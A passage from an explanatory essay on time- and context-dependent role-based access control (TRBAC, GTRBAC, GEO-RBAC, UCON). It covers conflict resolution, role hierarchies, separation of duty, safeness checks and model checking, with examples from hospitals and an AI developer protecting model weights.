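1. Some pairs of events are direct opposites, such as enabling and disabling a role, assigning and removing a user, or activating and deactivating a role in the same session. The system settles these by TRBAC's rule, in which priority decides and the negative event wins a tie.
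2. A user may ask to activate a role at the very moment when another event disables it or removes her assignment. The activation fails, whatever its priority, because it depends on both the open role and the assignment.
3. The system applies the duration and activation constraints in force to whatever events remain.

Example 4.1 in the article shows why the order matters. It takes the four events of TRBAC's own example and adds a user's request to activate R1. Three of the five events concern R1, with priority High (H) or Very High (VH):

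- VH: enable R1
- H: disable R1
- VH: activate R1 for *u*

If the system handled activations first, it would refuse the user's request because of the event that disables R1. It would then discard that event, because the enabling of R1 has higher priority. The user would be denied an enabled role because of an event that never took effect. In the correct order, the system first discards the disabling of R1, and the user's request then succeeds.

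In the last version of the example, two users ask to activate R1, *u*₁ with priority VH and *u*₂ with priority H, but a constraint allows only one activation. Both requests remain after the first two steps. In the third, the system refuses *u*₂'s request because it has the lower priority. R1 ends up enabled, with *u*₁ using it.

A request to activate a role has the same priority as the assignment that entitles the user to it, so an administrator can decide beforehand who comes first. When priorities don't determine who gets the role, GTRBAC leaves the choice to the implementer. For example, if seven people request a role that allows five users at once, the system might favour those who asked furthest in advance.

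A high-priority request can't override a GTRBAC constraint that is in force, whereas an administrator's request can always override TRBAC's schedule. If a role allows one user at a time, a second engineer can't activate it during an emergency, however high her priority, until an administrator switches off the constraint. If the constraint follows a calendar, the administrator can't switch it off with a run-time request and has to change the policy itself. An organization that uses such limits should therefore decide in advance how to lift them in an emergency.

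Constraints can also conflict, as when one duration constraint keeps a role enabled during hours when another keeps it disabled. GTRBAC resolves this the same way it resolves a conflict between an event that enables a role and one that disables it. For limits on use, an individual allowance replaces the default, but the role-wide total still applies to everyone. Mary, for example, can use the video library for ten hours instead of the usual six, but not after subscribers' combined use reaches 600 hours.

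### Working out the next state

To enforce these limits, the system keeps a record of each role's status, permissions, assigned users, and remaining active time and number of activations. Within that record, each assigned user has a similar record that lists the sessions in which she is using the role and the time left in each.

An algorithm called ComputeST updates these records at every tick of the clock, in six steps:

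1. It adds and removes assignments and carries out deactivations.
2. It closes the roles that are due to close and empties their session lists.
3. It clears any role-wide limits that have lapsed.
4. It opens the roles that are due to open and loads their limits.
5. It admits new activations and deducts them from the number remaining.
6. It deducts the time that current sessions are using.

Because closures come before new activations, the system never charges a role for sessions that have just ended.

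Joshi and colleagues give the cost of one update as

O(n_R(n_U + n_P + n_Sm))

Here n_R is the number of roles, n_U the number of users, n_P the number of permissions, and n_Sm the maximum number of sessions the system allows. The O means that the work grows no faster than the expression in brackets, apart from a constant factor. The three products come from changes to user assignments, changes to permission assignments, and new activations. With 50 roles, 1,000 users, 3,000 permissions and 500 sessions, the expression is 50 × 4,500 = 225,000, an amount of work a modern computer could do every second.

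That speed matters because the updates may have to be frequent. The article's finest calendar is Hours, but the hospital policy has ten-minute delays, so a working system would need to update at least every ten minutes. To cut off a user promptly when her time runs out, it would probably have to update at least once a minute.

The formula covers only the update itself. Before each update, the system must work out which events the timetables, triggers and requests have caused. The technical report gives the complexity of that step as O(n_T + n_RQ + n_R(n_Sm + n_U)), where n_T is the number of constraints and triggers and n_RQ is the number of run-time requests due at that moment. Neither step should strain the hardware for an organization of ordinary size. Writing rules that do what the administrator intends is harder, as the trainee policy shows.

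## What happens to inheritance and separation of duty when roles keep different hours?

GTRBAC's timetables and activation limits each apply to a single role, but many organizations arrange their roles in a hierarchy, where a senior role normally has the permissions of the junior roles below it. If software engineer is senior to programmer, any permission an administrator gives to the programmer role also goes to every software engineer. But if the programmer role closes at 18:00 and the software engineer role stays open until 20:00, it is unclear whether an engineer still has the programmers' permissions at 19:00. Neither TRBAC nor the first version of GTRBAC has a rule for such cases.

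### What a senior role passes on

Joshi, Bertino and Ghafoor (2002), in *Temporal Hierarchies and Inheritance Semantics for GTRBAC*, start by distinguishing two things that a senior role can give its holders: the junior role's permissions, and the right to activate the junior role without a separate assignment to it. A hierarchy can pass on either or both.

| Type of hierarchy | Permissions from activating only the senior role | Can its holder also activate the junior role? |
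|---|---|---|
| Inheritance-only | Those of both roles | No |
| Activation-only | Those of the senior role | Yes |
| Combined | Those of both roles | Yes |

The type of hierarchy affects how little access a user can take at a time. Suppose three roles form a chain, each with its own permissions, and an engineer holds the top one. Under an inheritance-only hierarchy, she gets all three sets of permissions whenever she works. A combined hierarchy lets her activate any one of the roles and inherit the permissions of those below it, which gives three options. An activation-only hierarchy lets her activate any selection of the roles, which gives 2³ − 1 = 7 options.

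The choice also determines whether a limit on the junior role works. A company with five licences for a program might allow only five activations of the programmer role at once. Software engineers who inherit the permission can run the program without activating that role, so the system doesn't count them. Inheriting the permission also lets them avoid limits on how long the role can be active. Under an activation-only hierarchy, they must activate the programmer role first, so the limits hold. But an activation-only hierarchy causes a problem when the limit is meant to count staff. If a hospital allows five nurses on duty and three doctors have to activate the nurse role to get its permissions, only two places remain for nurses.

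### When only one of the two roles is open

In their basic form, these links ignore opening hours. Joshi and colleagues add a weakly restricted form, which requires one of the two roles to be enabled, and a strongly restricted form, which requires both. For a senior role *x* and a junior role *y* at time *t*, the conditions are:

- Weak inheritance: *x* is enabled at *t*.
- Weak activation: *y* is enabled at *t*.
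- Strong inheritance or activation: *x* and *y* are both enabled at *t*.

The two weak conditions differ in which role must be open. A user inherits permissions by activating the senior role, so that role must be open. To activate the junior role, she needs that one to be open instead. The engineer working at 19:00 therefore keeps the programmers' permissions under weak inheritance but loses them under strong inheritance.

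The papers illustrate the difference with a part-time doctor role, open from 07:00 to 10:00 and from 15:00 to 18:00. It is senior, through inheritance-only links, to the day and night doctor roles, which still change over at 09:00 and 21:00.

| Time | Junior role open | Permissions inherited under the weak form | Permissions inherited under the strong form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 07:00–08:00 | Night doctor | Day and night | Night |
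| 08:00–09:00 | Night doctor | Day and night | Night |
| 09:00–10:00 | Day doctor | Day and night | Day |
| 10:00–15:00 | Day doctor | None, as the part-time role is closed | None |
| 15:00–18:00, all three hours | Day doctor | Day and night | Day |
| 18:00–07:00 | Day doctor until 21:00, then night doctor | None, as the part-time role is closed | None |

Under the strong form, if a doctor activates the part-time role at 07:00 and stays logged in, her permissions switch automatically from night to day at 09:00. Software that copied the permissions into her session at login would leave her with the night permissions after 09:00.

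In their 2005 article, Joshi and colleagues say that the strong form reflects the mutual exclusion of the day and night permissions. However, it keeps them apart only because the two junior roles are never enabled together. If the hospital enabled both for half an hour at the morning handover, a part-time doctor would have both sets of permissions during that time. *Dependencies and Separation of Duty Constraints in GTRBAC* (Joshi, Bertino and colleagues, 2003) defines a rule that would prevent this overlap by forbidding any two roles in a set from being enabled at once. It also defines the reverse, which forbids any two from being disabled at once, for services that must always have someone available.

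The weak form suits a senior role with broader duties. In another of the 2002 examples, a senior security administrator works from 20:00 to 23:00 and needs the permissions of two junior administrator roles for maintenance. The first junior role ends at 17:00 and the second at 21:00. Under the strong form, she would have the second role's permissions until 21:00 and neither role's after that.

The risk of weak inheritance is that closing a role doesn't withdraw its permissions from everyone. Suppose a role that can read checkpoints is junior to a training lead's role. If an administrator closes the checkpoint role after a suspected theft, the lead can still read the checkpoints until the administrator also closes the lead's role.

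With weak activation, closing the senior role does not stop its holders from using the junior ones. In the 2002 paper's example, the general doctor role is never open, but anyone assigned to it can activate the day doctor role by day and the night doctor role by night. Strong activation requires the senior role to be open too. A supervising doctor whose role is open from 07:00 to 09:00 and from 10:00 to 12:00 can activate the night role in the first period and the day role in the second. When the supervising role closes, the system must end any activation of a junior role that depended on it.

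Longer chains can produce odd results. Suppose roles r₁ to r₄ run from senior to junior, and only r₁ and r₄ are open. With unrestricted activation-only links, a holder of r₁ can activate r₄. With weak activation-only links she can't, because she would have to go through r₂ and r₃, which are closed. Under the definition of weak inheritance, a user of r₁ gets the permissions assigned to r₂, which is closed, but not those assigned to r₄, which is open. An administrator who wants r₁ to reach r₄ regardless of the roles between them should link the two directly.

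GTRBAC can also schedule the link between roles itself. For example, a supervisor's role could become senior to her team's roles only at the end of each week, when she reads their documents to review progress. The 2002 paper leaves open how different types of link work together among the same roles. *Formal foundations for hybrid hierarchies in GTRBAC* addresses this with a "uniquely activable set", which describes the access a user gets from holding one role in the hierarchy.

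### Three forms of separation of duty

Separation of duty is a rule that stops one person from holding or using two roles that together would let them commit fraud or approve their own work. A common example is barring the employee who authorizes a cheque from also cashing it.

When roles keep different hours, a separation-of-duty policy has to specify whether someone may hold two conflicting roles one after the other. The 2003 paper lists nearly forty kinds of separation and lets each apply at set times, but its definitions compare only what people hold or can do at the same moment. The 2005 article adds kinds that compare what people hold or can do at different moments.

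Let *r* and *r*′ be two conflicting roles, and let the rule apply during the recurring intervals of a timetable (I, P), any one of which is τ. As before, A(*u*, *r*) is the set of moments when user *u* is assigned to *r*, and Sol(I, P) is the set of moments in the timetable. The three forms are:

- Weak: A(*u*, *r*) ∩ A(*u*, *r*′) ∩ Sol(I, P) = ∅. The user never holds both roles at the same moment.
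- Strong: for every τ, either A(*u*, *r*) ∩ τ = ∅ or A(*u*, *r*′) ∩ τ = ∅. The user holds at most one of the roles in each interval, but can change roles between intervals.
- Extended strong: either A(*u*, *r*) ∩ Sol(I, P) = ∅ or A(*u*, *r*′) ∩ Sol(I, P) = ∅. The user holds at most one of the roles across all the intervals together.

These labels are unrelated to weakly and strongly restricted hierarchies. All three forms also exist for activation, so an organization can let someone hold both roles but use only one in each interval.

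An engineer at an AI developer might hold both a training role, which lets her change a model, and a release-approval role, which lets her decide whether the company may release it. In the table, the rule applies at all hours, and its intervals are either single weeks or blocks of four weeks.

| What she would hold | Weak | Strong, one-week intervals | Strong, four-week intervals | Extended strong |
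|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both roles on Tuesday | Refused | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| Training on Monday, approval on Thursday | Permitted | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| Training in week 1, approval in week 2 | Permitted | Permitted | Refused | Refused |
| Training in week 4, approval in week 5 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Refused |

If she trains a model in week 1 and approves it in week 2, the weak form and the weekly strong form both let her approve her own work. Longer intervals help, but she can still switch roles between intervals. The extended strong form prevents this. But with no end date, it bars her from ever approving a release after a single week of training work, which may leave a small team without enough approvers.

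As a compromise, the timetable's outer bounds can span the period from the start of a training run to the model's release, so that the extended strong form applies to that project and then lapses. When the dates are unknown, a trigger could switch on a rule of fixed length, say 90 days, when the run begins.

Even so, the rule separates roles regardless of which model the engineer works on. If the company has two models in progress, someone who trained one can't approve the other unless each model has its own pair of roles. A better rule here would bar anyone from approving a model they have trained. The 2003 paper cites a rule of this kind from earlier work, which bars users from acting on an object they have already acted on.

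### Where one interval ends

In the 2005 article's example, Dr Smith may be either a day doctor or a night doctor on a given day. The formula is stricter than this description because it treats each week's working days as one interval. If Smith is a day doctor on Monday, the strong form bars him from the night doctor role for the rest of the working week. The extended strong form would restrict him to one of the two roles for all working days from 1 January 2003.

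The way an administrator writes the timetable can therefore change the rule. Both of these periodic expressions cover Monday to Friday:

- all·Weeks + 2·Days ▷ 5·Days
- all·Weeks + {2, 3, 4, 5, 6}·Days ▷ 1·Days

The first denotes one five-day interval, and the second five one-day intervals. Both contain the same moments, so the weak and extended strong forms give the same result with either. Under the strong form, Smith is kept in one role all week with the first but can change roles every day with the second.

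### Conflicts that come through a hierarchy

A hierarchy can also let users bypass a rule that checks only role assignments, as Joshi and colleagues show in the 2003 paper. Suppose the rule prevents an administrator from assigning our engineer to the approval role because she holds the training role. The administrator could still assign her to a release manager role that is senior to the approval role in an activation-only hierarchy, and she could then activate the approval role without breaking the rule. The paper therefore defines further rules that cover every role a user can activate, by any route.

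When roles have timetables, such a route may exist only at certain hours. If the link is strongly restricted, she can use it only while the release manager and approval roles are both enabled. A separation-of-duty check run at noon could therefore miss a conflict that appears at midnight.

### What an expiring grant leaves out

A company that issues expiring grants individually could give the engineer a training grant that ends on Friday evening and an approval grant that begins on Monday morning. Each grant is valid on its own, and its expiry time doesn't show which conflicting role she held earlier, so the company would need a separate rule that checks past grants.

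Entra, Microsoft's identity management service, can check for conflicts, but only against a user's current access. Administrators mark bundles of access, called access packages, as incompatible. According to Microsoft's *Configure separation of duties checks for an access package in entitlement management*, Entra then rejects requests from anyone already assigned to an incompatible package. In Microsoft's example, an accounting specialist who requests sales access can proceed with the request after giving up the accounting access. This is equivalent to the weak form of separation. The check is less useful when grants are short, because the conflict disappears as soon as the first grant ends. An engineer with a two-hour training grant in the morning could request approval rights in the afternoon.

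A look-back rule may not be hard to add. If the company keeps a log of past grants, the script that issues approval grants could search it for any training grant in the previous 90 days. GTRBAC needs a similar log to enforce its stronger forms of separation of duty. In the 2005 article, Joshi and colleagues outline a method that counts how many conflicting roles a user has at one moment, which can enforce only the weak form. GTRBAC's original triggers can't enforce the stronger forms either, because they respond only to events that occur together. The 2003 paper extends the triggers to refer to events in a stated earlier period.

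One advantage of a schedule over a script that searches past grants is that an administrator can check future assignments against the separation rule before the week begins. The administrator might find that everyone qualified to approve Thursday's release is due to hold the training role on Monday. With the script, the administrator would discover this problem only on Thursday, when the script had refused every qualified approver.

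## Can conditions other than time switch a role on?

A timetable is only a rough guide to when people need access. The on-call rota shows when a developer may need an engineer, but only an open incident (the record that something has failed and needs attention) shows that it needs her now. If her shift lasts a week and she repairs two faults that take two hours each, a role that follows the rota is active for 168 hours, but she needs it for only four. The timetable can also be too strict if it switches the role off at the end of her shift when she is halfway through a repair.

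TRBAC and GTRBAC have no rule that can look up an incident. Their triggers respond to events inside the access system, so a separate program would have to watch for incidents and send run-time requests to open and close the role. If a closing request got lost, the role would stay open until another rule closed it. Other models directly test context conditions, which are facts other than the user's identity that access depends on, such as a place, a device or an open incident.

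### Conditions on permissions

Covington, Long and colleagues (2001), in *Securing Context-Aware Applications Using Environment Roles*, designed a model of this kind for the Aware Home, a house at the Georgia Institute of Technology with sensors that track its residents. An administrator names each relevant condition, such as "weekdays" or "in the kitchen", and defines it by the time or by sensor readings. Covington and colleagues call these named conditions environment roles, although nobody holds them. The system activates an environment role whenever the current time or sensor readings match its definition.

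The permission assignment of basic RBAC then gains a third part:

PA ⊆ P × R × 2ᴱᴿ

ER is the set of environment roles, and 2ᴱᴿ is the set of all its subsets. Each entry links a permission and an ordinary role to the environment roles that must be active at the time of the request. In the paper's example, children may use the intercom only on weekdays and only from the kitchen. Alice always has the child role, but she has permission to use the intercom only when both conditions are met. Another rule depends on a condition alone and requires no ordinary role. It lets the house call an emergency contact when a resident falls and injures himself.

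*An Integrated Approach to Engineer and Enforce Context Constraints in RBAC Environments* (Strembeck and Neumann, 2004) also attaches conditions to permissions. Its context constraint is a list of conditions that must all hold. Each condition compares the current value of an attribute with a fixed value or another attribute, such as today's date with the expiry date in a digital contract. In the paper's example of an online examination, students may open only their own papers, on registered computers and at the set time.

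Strembeck and Neumann's software, xoRBAC, can take facts from databases, log files and the status of other programs as well as from physical sensors. This suits an AI developer, which already records its incidents and training jobs in software. They also recommend writing down conditions that the software can't yet enforce, so that security staff know which of their aims the system does not meet.

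### Conditions on roles

In Bertino, Catania and colleagues (2005), in *GEO-RBAC*, the condition applies to role enabling. Each role has a name *r* and an area *e*, such as taxi driver for the roads of Milan. The user chooses roles at login, and the roles enabled in session *s* at position *p* are

{ ⟨*r*, *e*⟩ ∈ SessionRoles(*s*) : m_r(*p*) lies within *e* }

The function m_r converts the raw position into the kind of place the role uses, such as a point on a road. In the paper's example, Paul holds a citizen role for the whole of Milan and a tourist role for the centre. When he leaves the centre, the system disables the tourist role for him but not for tourists who are still in the centre. TRBAC would need a named exception to bar only him.

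The raw position comes from the user's own GPS device or phone, and Bertino and colleagues leave the problem of false positions to future work. Even a true position can be converted to the wrong place. One of their functions places a driver at the nearest point on a road, so a driver in a field still counts as on the road. If a developer converted positions to the nearest room, someone in the car park might be able to use a role meant for the data centre.

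Conditions can also determine which roles a user has. *Adding Attributes to Role-Based Access Control* (Kuhn, Coyne and Weil, 2010) describes "dynamic roles", in which a program works out the user's role from attributes such as the time of day. The program may be allowed to choose any role, or only one that the organization has already authorized for that user. The restricted version is safer because a false attribute can then give the user only an authorized role.

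In the "role-centric" version, Kuhn and colleagues keep ordinary role assignments and use attributes only to take permissions away. A user gets the permissions of her active roles that the attribute rules also allow. An auditor can therefore look at the roles alone to find the most permissions anyone could obtain. An open incident could give an engineer access only if she already held the right role.

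Combining roles and attributes can also cut the number of rules. With ten yes-or-no attributes, a system might need 2¹⁰ = 1,024 roles, or as many rules, to cover every combination. If four of the attributes rarely change and six change often, Kuhn and colleagues count at most 2⁴ = 16 roles and 2⁶ = 64 rules. The saving depends on using the same 64 rules for every role, because a separate set for each role would bring the total back to 16 × 64 = 1,024. The American standard *Information Technology* (INCITS, 2012) set out a framework for combining roles with changing constraints, but the American National Standards Institute now lists it as historical.

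*A Policy Model and Framework for Context-Aware Access Control to Information Resources* (Kayes, Han and colleagues, 2017) applies conditions to both role assignments and permissions. In its example, Bob has had a heart attack, and Jane is a general practitioner who is not his usual doctor. She can take the emergency doctor role and read his emergency records while she is in the emergency room and his condition is critical. The access rule concerns one patient, so Bob's heart attack does not give her access to anyone else's records. An AI developer could similarly have an incident give access only to the model that has failed.

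Another of their policies lets a nurse read a patient's past medical history only if a general practitioner is present in the same place. A condition like this would close the gap in GTRBAC's trainee policy, which checks that Elizabeth has started work but not that she is still there. But someone has to write each policy, and Kayes and colleagues estimate that a full patient records system could need up to 500 of them for 138 kinds of health professional.

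### When the incident closes mid-session

The effect of a condition also depends on when the system checks it. Suppose an incident opens at 02:00, and an engineer activates the incident role at 02:10. At 02:50 she starts copying a large checkpoint, which will take half an hour. A colleague closes the incident at 03:00, and at 03:05 the engineer tries to open a second checkpoint.

| When the system checks for an open incident | Her request at 03:05 | The copy she began at 02:50 |
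|---|---|---|
| Once, when she activates the role | Allowed | Continues |
| At every request | Refused | Continues, if the whole copy counts as one request |
| Once an hour, starting at 02:10 | Allowed | Continues, unless the system stops it at 03:10 |
| Whenever the incident's status changes, ending the role if it has closed | Refused | Depends on whether the system also stops work in progress |
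| Throughout her use of the file | Refused | Stops soon after 03:00 |

Context constraints and GEO-RBAC are both evaluated at each access request. xoRBAC reads the relevant facts each time, and each GEO-RBAC request includes the user's position. With dynamic roles, the result depends on how often the program recomputes the role.

Covington and colleagues find that checking every environment role at each request would add too much overhead, so they suggest giving an active environment role a lifetime. If "business hours" becomes active at 13:00, for example, it can stay active for four hours without another check. A lifetime works less well for an incident, since nobody knows in advance when it will end. For conditions that may change unexpectedly, the sensor software in their design notifies the access system of each change.

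OASIS, a role-based system from the University of Cambridge, applies the same idea to role activation. Bacon, Moody and Yao attach a membership rule to each active role, and the system deactivates the role as soon as any condition in the rule becomes false. Of the role designs, this one suits an incident best, because the engineer loses the role even if she makes no further request.

Park and Sandhu (2004), in *The UCONABC Usage Control Model*, treat access as something that continues over time. Usage control, or UCON, can test a condition before use, during use or both. It can also require the user to carry out duties, and update facts about the user or the file as a result of the use. Sandhu and Park (2003), in *Usage Control*, define conditions as environmental requirements that don't depend on the user or the resource. "An incident is open" fits this definition, but "her name is on the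 rota" is a fact about the user, so UCON would treat it as part of her authorization.

Continuous checks are harder to build than to define. *A general obligation model and continuity* (2008) criticizes UCON for oversimplifying what a session of use is, and finds that UCON and its implementations lack a comprehensive way to enforce rules during use. Newer software, including the open-source library Casbin, offers such checks. According to Casbin's documentation, programmers add UCON conditions in code, not in the policy file, so an auditor who read only that file would miss them.

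Even a perfect continuous check can't take back what someone has already copied. In the example, a third of the checkpoint is on the engineer's machine by 03:00. If she had started at 02:20, she would have all of it. Cutting her off could also leave a file half written, as when GTRBAC closes a role mid-transaction, so a developer could let her finish writing while refusing any new reads.

### Who can change the fact?

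A condition protects the weights only if the people it restricts can't easily make it true. Covington and colleagues describe a system that bars users from playing videos when the processor is busy. A user could run heavy programs to stop everyone else from watching. They propose basing important rules only on facts that malicious users can't affect. The time of day meets this test, but many facts that show a real need for access don't, because the people doing the work also create the records of it.

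Covington and colleagues use encryption and certificates to protect messages between sensors and the access system. This stops an outsider from forging a message, but it does not stop an employee from opening a false incident, which the incident system would then pass on correctly.

"A training job is running" is a natural condition for the training program's own role, since the program needs to save checkpoints only while it runs. It works badly for engineers because, when the job crashes, the condition becomes false just as somebody needs to examine the last checkpoint. "The run has not finished" would be a better condition for them. Either condition should specify a particular run that someone else has approved. Otherwise, anyone who can submit jobs could start a small one to activate the role.

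"An incident is open" comes closest to showing real need, but it may also be the easiest condition to fake. If any engineer can open an incident, the role differs little from one she can activate at will, except that opening the incident leaves a record. The developer could count only incidents that a monitoring program opens or a second person confirms. An engineer who can interfere with the system might still cause a small fault to set off the monitoring. She might also leave an incident open after finishing the repair, so the role also needs a time limit.

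The condition "her name is on the rota" depends on whoever can edit the rota. Engineers swap shifts for ordinary reasons, so a dishonest swap would be hard to notice. Requiring both engineers to confirm a swap would stop one from adding herself alone. The condition is still a timetable, with the same 164 unneeded hours as before, but it follows shift changes without anyone editing the access rules.

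"She is using a managed workstation" means that the company controls the computer's software and settings. Its IT staff can change whether a workstation is managed, but the engineer normally can't. The condition stops a thief who has only her password, but not one who has taken over her workstation, or an engineer who steals weights from her own desk. It also isn't evidence that she needs access, so it can only supplement the other conditions.

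### When the source is down

A condition in xoRBAC is either true or false, so whoever builds the system must decide what happens when a source doesn't respond. Treating the condition as false means an outage shuts out people who need access, while treating it as true means an attacker can get in by disabling the source. Systems that wait for messages about changes have a similar weakness, because a failed source can't send a message that the incident has closed. Giving each report a short lifetime limits the problem, since the role then closes unless the source keeps confirming the condition.

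The right lifetime depends on how fast the fact changes and what a refusal would cost:

| Condition | What a refusal during an outage would do | Possible fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Training run not finished | Stop the program from saving checkpoints, so that a crash loses more work | Let the program keep saving for a limited time, but do not let new users in |
| Incident open | Shut out the engineer during a failure that may have caused the outage | Have a second person open the role for a short period |
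| Name on the rota | Shut out the engineer on duty | Use the last saved rota, which is correct except for recent swaps |
| Managed workstation | Shut out everyone, including staff on approved machines | Accept a recent certificate, at the risk of admitting a stolen laptop |

Requiring several conditions narrows access but makes outages more frequent. If a role depends on three sources, each available 99.9% of the time and failing independently, all three are available 0.999³ ≈ 99.7% of the time, so the role would be unavailable for about 26 hours a year, compared with about 9 hours for a single source. In practice, the failures are unlikely to be independent. A network fault could stop a training run and the incident system together, which would disable the role when the engineer most needs it.

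Contradictory reports can show that a source has failed. Covington and colleagues let an administrator state that two environment roles, such as "weekday" and "weekend", must never be active together. Sensors determine which roles are active, so the system can't prevent a contradiction, but it can report one. At an AI developer, a similar rule could raise an alarm if one system listed a run as finished while another showed it still writing checkpoints.

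An emergency fallback also bypasses the normal conditions, so an attacker might cause an outage to use it. Strembeck and Neumann note that any system that lets people override its rules must audit the overrides to prevent or detect fraud. The developer should keep the audit log separate from the systems whose failure makes the override necessary.

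## Can a schedule of roles be checked before it takes effect?

An administrator can check a schedule of roles for mistakes before it takes effect. Some mistakes make the policy contradict itself, so it's unclear which roles the software should enable. Others leave the policy clear but give the wrong person access, or disable a role while somebody still needs it. Researchers have developed different checks for these problems.

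### Two policies that go wrong

Bertino and colleagues show with two short examples how TRBAC's triggers can cause trouble. Their Example 3.6 has a single trigger with no delay:

enable R → disable R

Suppose an administrator asks to enable R, with the lowest priority. The trigger disables R with the same priority, and disabling wins a tie. If the trigger fires, it blocks the request that set it off, but in TRBAC a blocked event can't set off a trigger. If the trigger doesn't fire, nothing blocks the request, so the trigger should have fired. Both cases are contradictory, so the policy has no consistent behaviour.

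Few people would write that rule on purpose, but two administrators could create the same contradiction with separate rules. If one writes "enable R → enable S" and the other writes "enable S → disable R", enabling R enables S, which in turn disables R.

Example 3.7 is easier to write by accident:

enable R → disable S
enable S → disable R

An AI developer might write these rules to stop its training role and its release-approval role from being open together. If somebody requests both roles at the same moment, again with the lowest priority, there are two consistent outcomes: either the first trigger fires, so R opens and S stays closed, or the second fires, so S opens and R stays closed. The triggers can't both fire, because each would block the event that set off the other. The policy doesn't specify which outcome should occur, so two programs could follow it correctly and open different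 roles.

### The safeness check

TRBAC's safeness check finds both problems by examining the triggers alone. It builds a dependency graph, in which each node is an event that some trigger can produce, together with its priority. The edges are of two kinds:

- A positive edge runs from X to Y if a trigger needs X to happen in order to produce Y.
- A negative edge runs from X to Y if X can block an event that a trigger needs in order to produce Y.

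In the paper's notation, a trigger that produces p:E and needs the event E′ gives the edges

⟨q:E′, +, p:E⟩ and ⟨r:conf(E′), −, p:E⟩, where q ⪯ r.

The event conf(E′) is the opposite of E′, so conf(enable R) is disable R. The condition q ⪯ r means that the opposing event has at least as high a priority as the event it would block. A policy is safe if no cycle in the graph contains a negative edge, because in such a cycle an event could block its own cause through a chain of triggers.

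| Policy | Relevant edges | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Example 3.6 | A negative edge from "disable R" to itself | Unsafe |
| Example 3.7 | A negative edge from "disable R" to "disable S", and another back | Unsafe |
| TRBAC's hospital schedule | Edges from the day nurse role's events to the trainee role's events, and none back | Safe |

If the printed definition is taken literally, the graph has edges for E′ only if some trigger can produce E′. In both faulty policies the administrator produces the openings, so the graphs would have no edges and the policies would pass the check. Bertino and colleagues include the negative edges when they work through these examples, and a programmer should do the same.

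A safe policy provably has exactly one behaviour for any sequence of run-time requests and any set of roles open at the start. This includes emergency requests that nobody foresaw, so administrators don't need to repeat the check before sending one. They can also change the timetable without rechecking, because periodic events are not part of the graph. Only adding or changing a trigger can make a safe policy unsafe.

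The algorithm finds the bad cycles by dividing the graph into strongly connected components, which are groups of nodes that can all reach one another. Every cycle lies inside one component, and any negative edge inside a component is part of a cycle, because a path leads from the edge's end back to its start. The algorithm therefore only has to look for a negative edge inside a component. Its running time is O(|R|²), where |R| is the size of the policy, so doubling the policy multiplies the work by at most about four. With a fixed number of priority levels, the running time falls to O(|R| log |R|).

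Bertino and colleagues built the check into a prototype that ran on an Oracle database. When an administrator adds or changes a trigger, the prototype updates the affected part of the graph and rejects the change if it would make the policy unsafe. A deletion needs no check because it can't create a cycle.

### Why the check rejects some harmless policies

Safeness guarantees that a schedule has exactly one behaviour, but a schedule that fails the check can also have exactly one, because the check considers how the triggers relate to each other and ignores whether they will ever fire. For example, it would reject "enable R → disable R" even if nothing in the organization ever enabled R.

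It also doesn't account for the priorities of future requests. In Example 3.6, a request with the usual top priority would open R without contradiction. The trigger would fire, but the request would override its closing event.

Delays may cause false alarms too, because the definition of the graph doesn't mention them. If a programmer treats delayed triggers like immediate ones, the check will reject "enable R → disable R after 2", a useful rule that closes a role two hours after it opens. That rule is unambiguous because the role opens and closes at different times. An administrator using GTRBAC could avoid the trigger by using a duration constraint to limit how long the role stays open.

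An exact test would avoid such false alarms, but Bertino and colleagues state that deciding whether a policy has a behaviour, or has only one, is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast in every case. The quick check is a reasonable compromise because an administrator can usually rewrite a rejected rule. Joshi and colleagues recommend removing a trigger to break the cycle. In Example 3.7, the administrator could keep only the trigger that closes the training role when release approval opens, and use the timetable at other times to prevent both roles from being open at once.

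GTRBAC reuses the check because its events include all of TRBAC's, its triggers depend on events in the same way, and no trigger can produce an activation.

This argument leaves out GTRBAC's limits on use. Suppose an engineer activates a role that a colleague is already using, and the activation switches on a limit of one user at a time. If the system gives priority to existing sessions, the limit would block the activation that switched it on, which is the same contradiction as in Example 3.6. The graph, as Joshi and colleagues define it, has no edge for a limit that blocks an activation, so the policy could pass the check.

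The safeness check deals with the kind of ambiguity that triggers introduce. A company that issues expiring grants one by one has no triggers, so the check is not an advantage over such grants.

### A clear policy can still let in the wrong person

Bertino and colleagues warn in a footnote that "safeness" refers only to unambiguous behaviour, whereas "safe" elsewhere in security usually means that no violation has occurred. For example, a policy with no triggers has an empty graph and always passes the safeness check, even if it leaves a role that can read model weights open to every employee day and night.

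The hospital schedule also passes, even in the version whose delayed trigger can let trainees in after an administrator has closed the day nurse role. The policy fully determines that outcome, although the hospital would not want it.

Finding such mistakes requires stating what should never happen and then searching for a way it could. Mondal, Sural and Atluri (2009), in *Towards Formal Security Analysis of GTRBAC using Timed Automata*, begin by asking whether a user will ever gain access to a given resource. They note that Harrison and colleagues showed this question to be undecidable for a very general model of access control, meaning that no program can answer it correctly for every system. Restricting the model can make the question decidable.

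Mondal and colleagues translate a GTRBAC policy into timed automata. A timed automaton is a diagram of states and permitted moves, with clocks that control when each move can happen. The translation creates several automata that run together:

- Each role has the states disabled, enabled and active, and a counter of its current users.
- Each permission is inactive or active, with a counter of the active roles that supply it.
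- Each user is idle or active, and sends signals to activate and deactivate roles.

All the automata run on a single clock. When a user's automaton sends an activation signal, the role's automaton must receive it at the same moment, so a user can't activate a disabled role.

The next step is to write the requirements in computation tree logic (CTL), a formal language for describing possible futures. A hospital could write its rule about trainees as

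AG ¬(trainee active ∧ day nurse disabled)

where A means "in every possible run" and G means "at every moment". This is a safety property, which states that something bad never happens. A liveness property states that something good eventually does. For example, AF (night doctor enabled) means that in every run the night doctor role opens at some point.

A program called a model checker then explores the states that the automata can reach. Arcile and André (2022) found in *Timed automata as a formalism for expressing security* that researchers most often use UPPAAL, which can print the steps that lead to a given state. If the model included an administrator who might close the nurse role during the trigger's two-hour delay, the steps would show the role closing and the trainees getting in afterwards, so the hospital could see which rule to change.

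Arcile and André describe a similar result from 2012. Geepalla and colleagues modelled a banking application whose access rules depended on time and place, and produced a sequence of steps that violated separation of duty. The system was small, however, and they translated its policy by hand.

### How far to trust a model checker

Even a complete search covers only the behaviour included in the formal model. In the simplest user automaton of Mondal and colleagues, the user activates a role and deactivates it at fixed times, t₁ and t₂. A thief with a stolen account could act at other times. To check whether a thief could reach the weights, a developer would need a formal model in which the user can act at any time.

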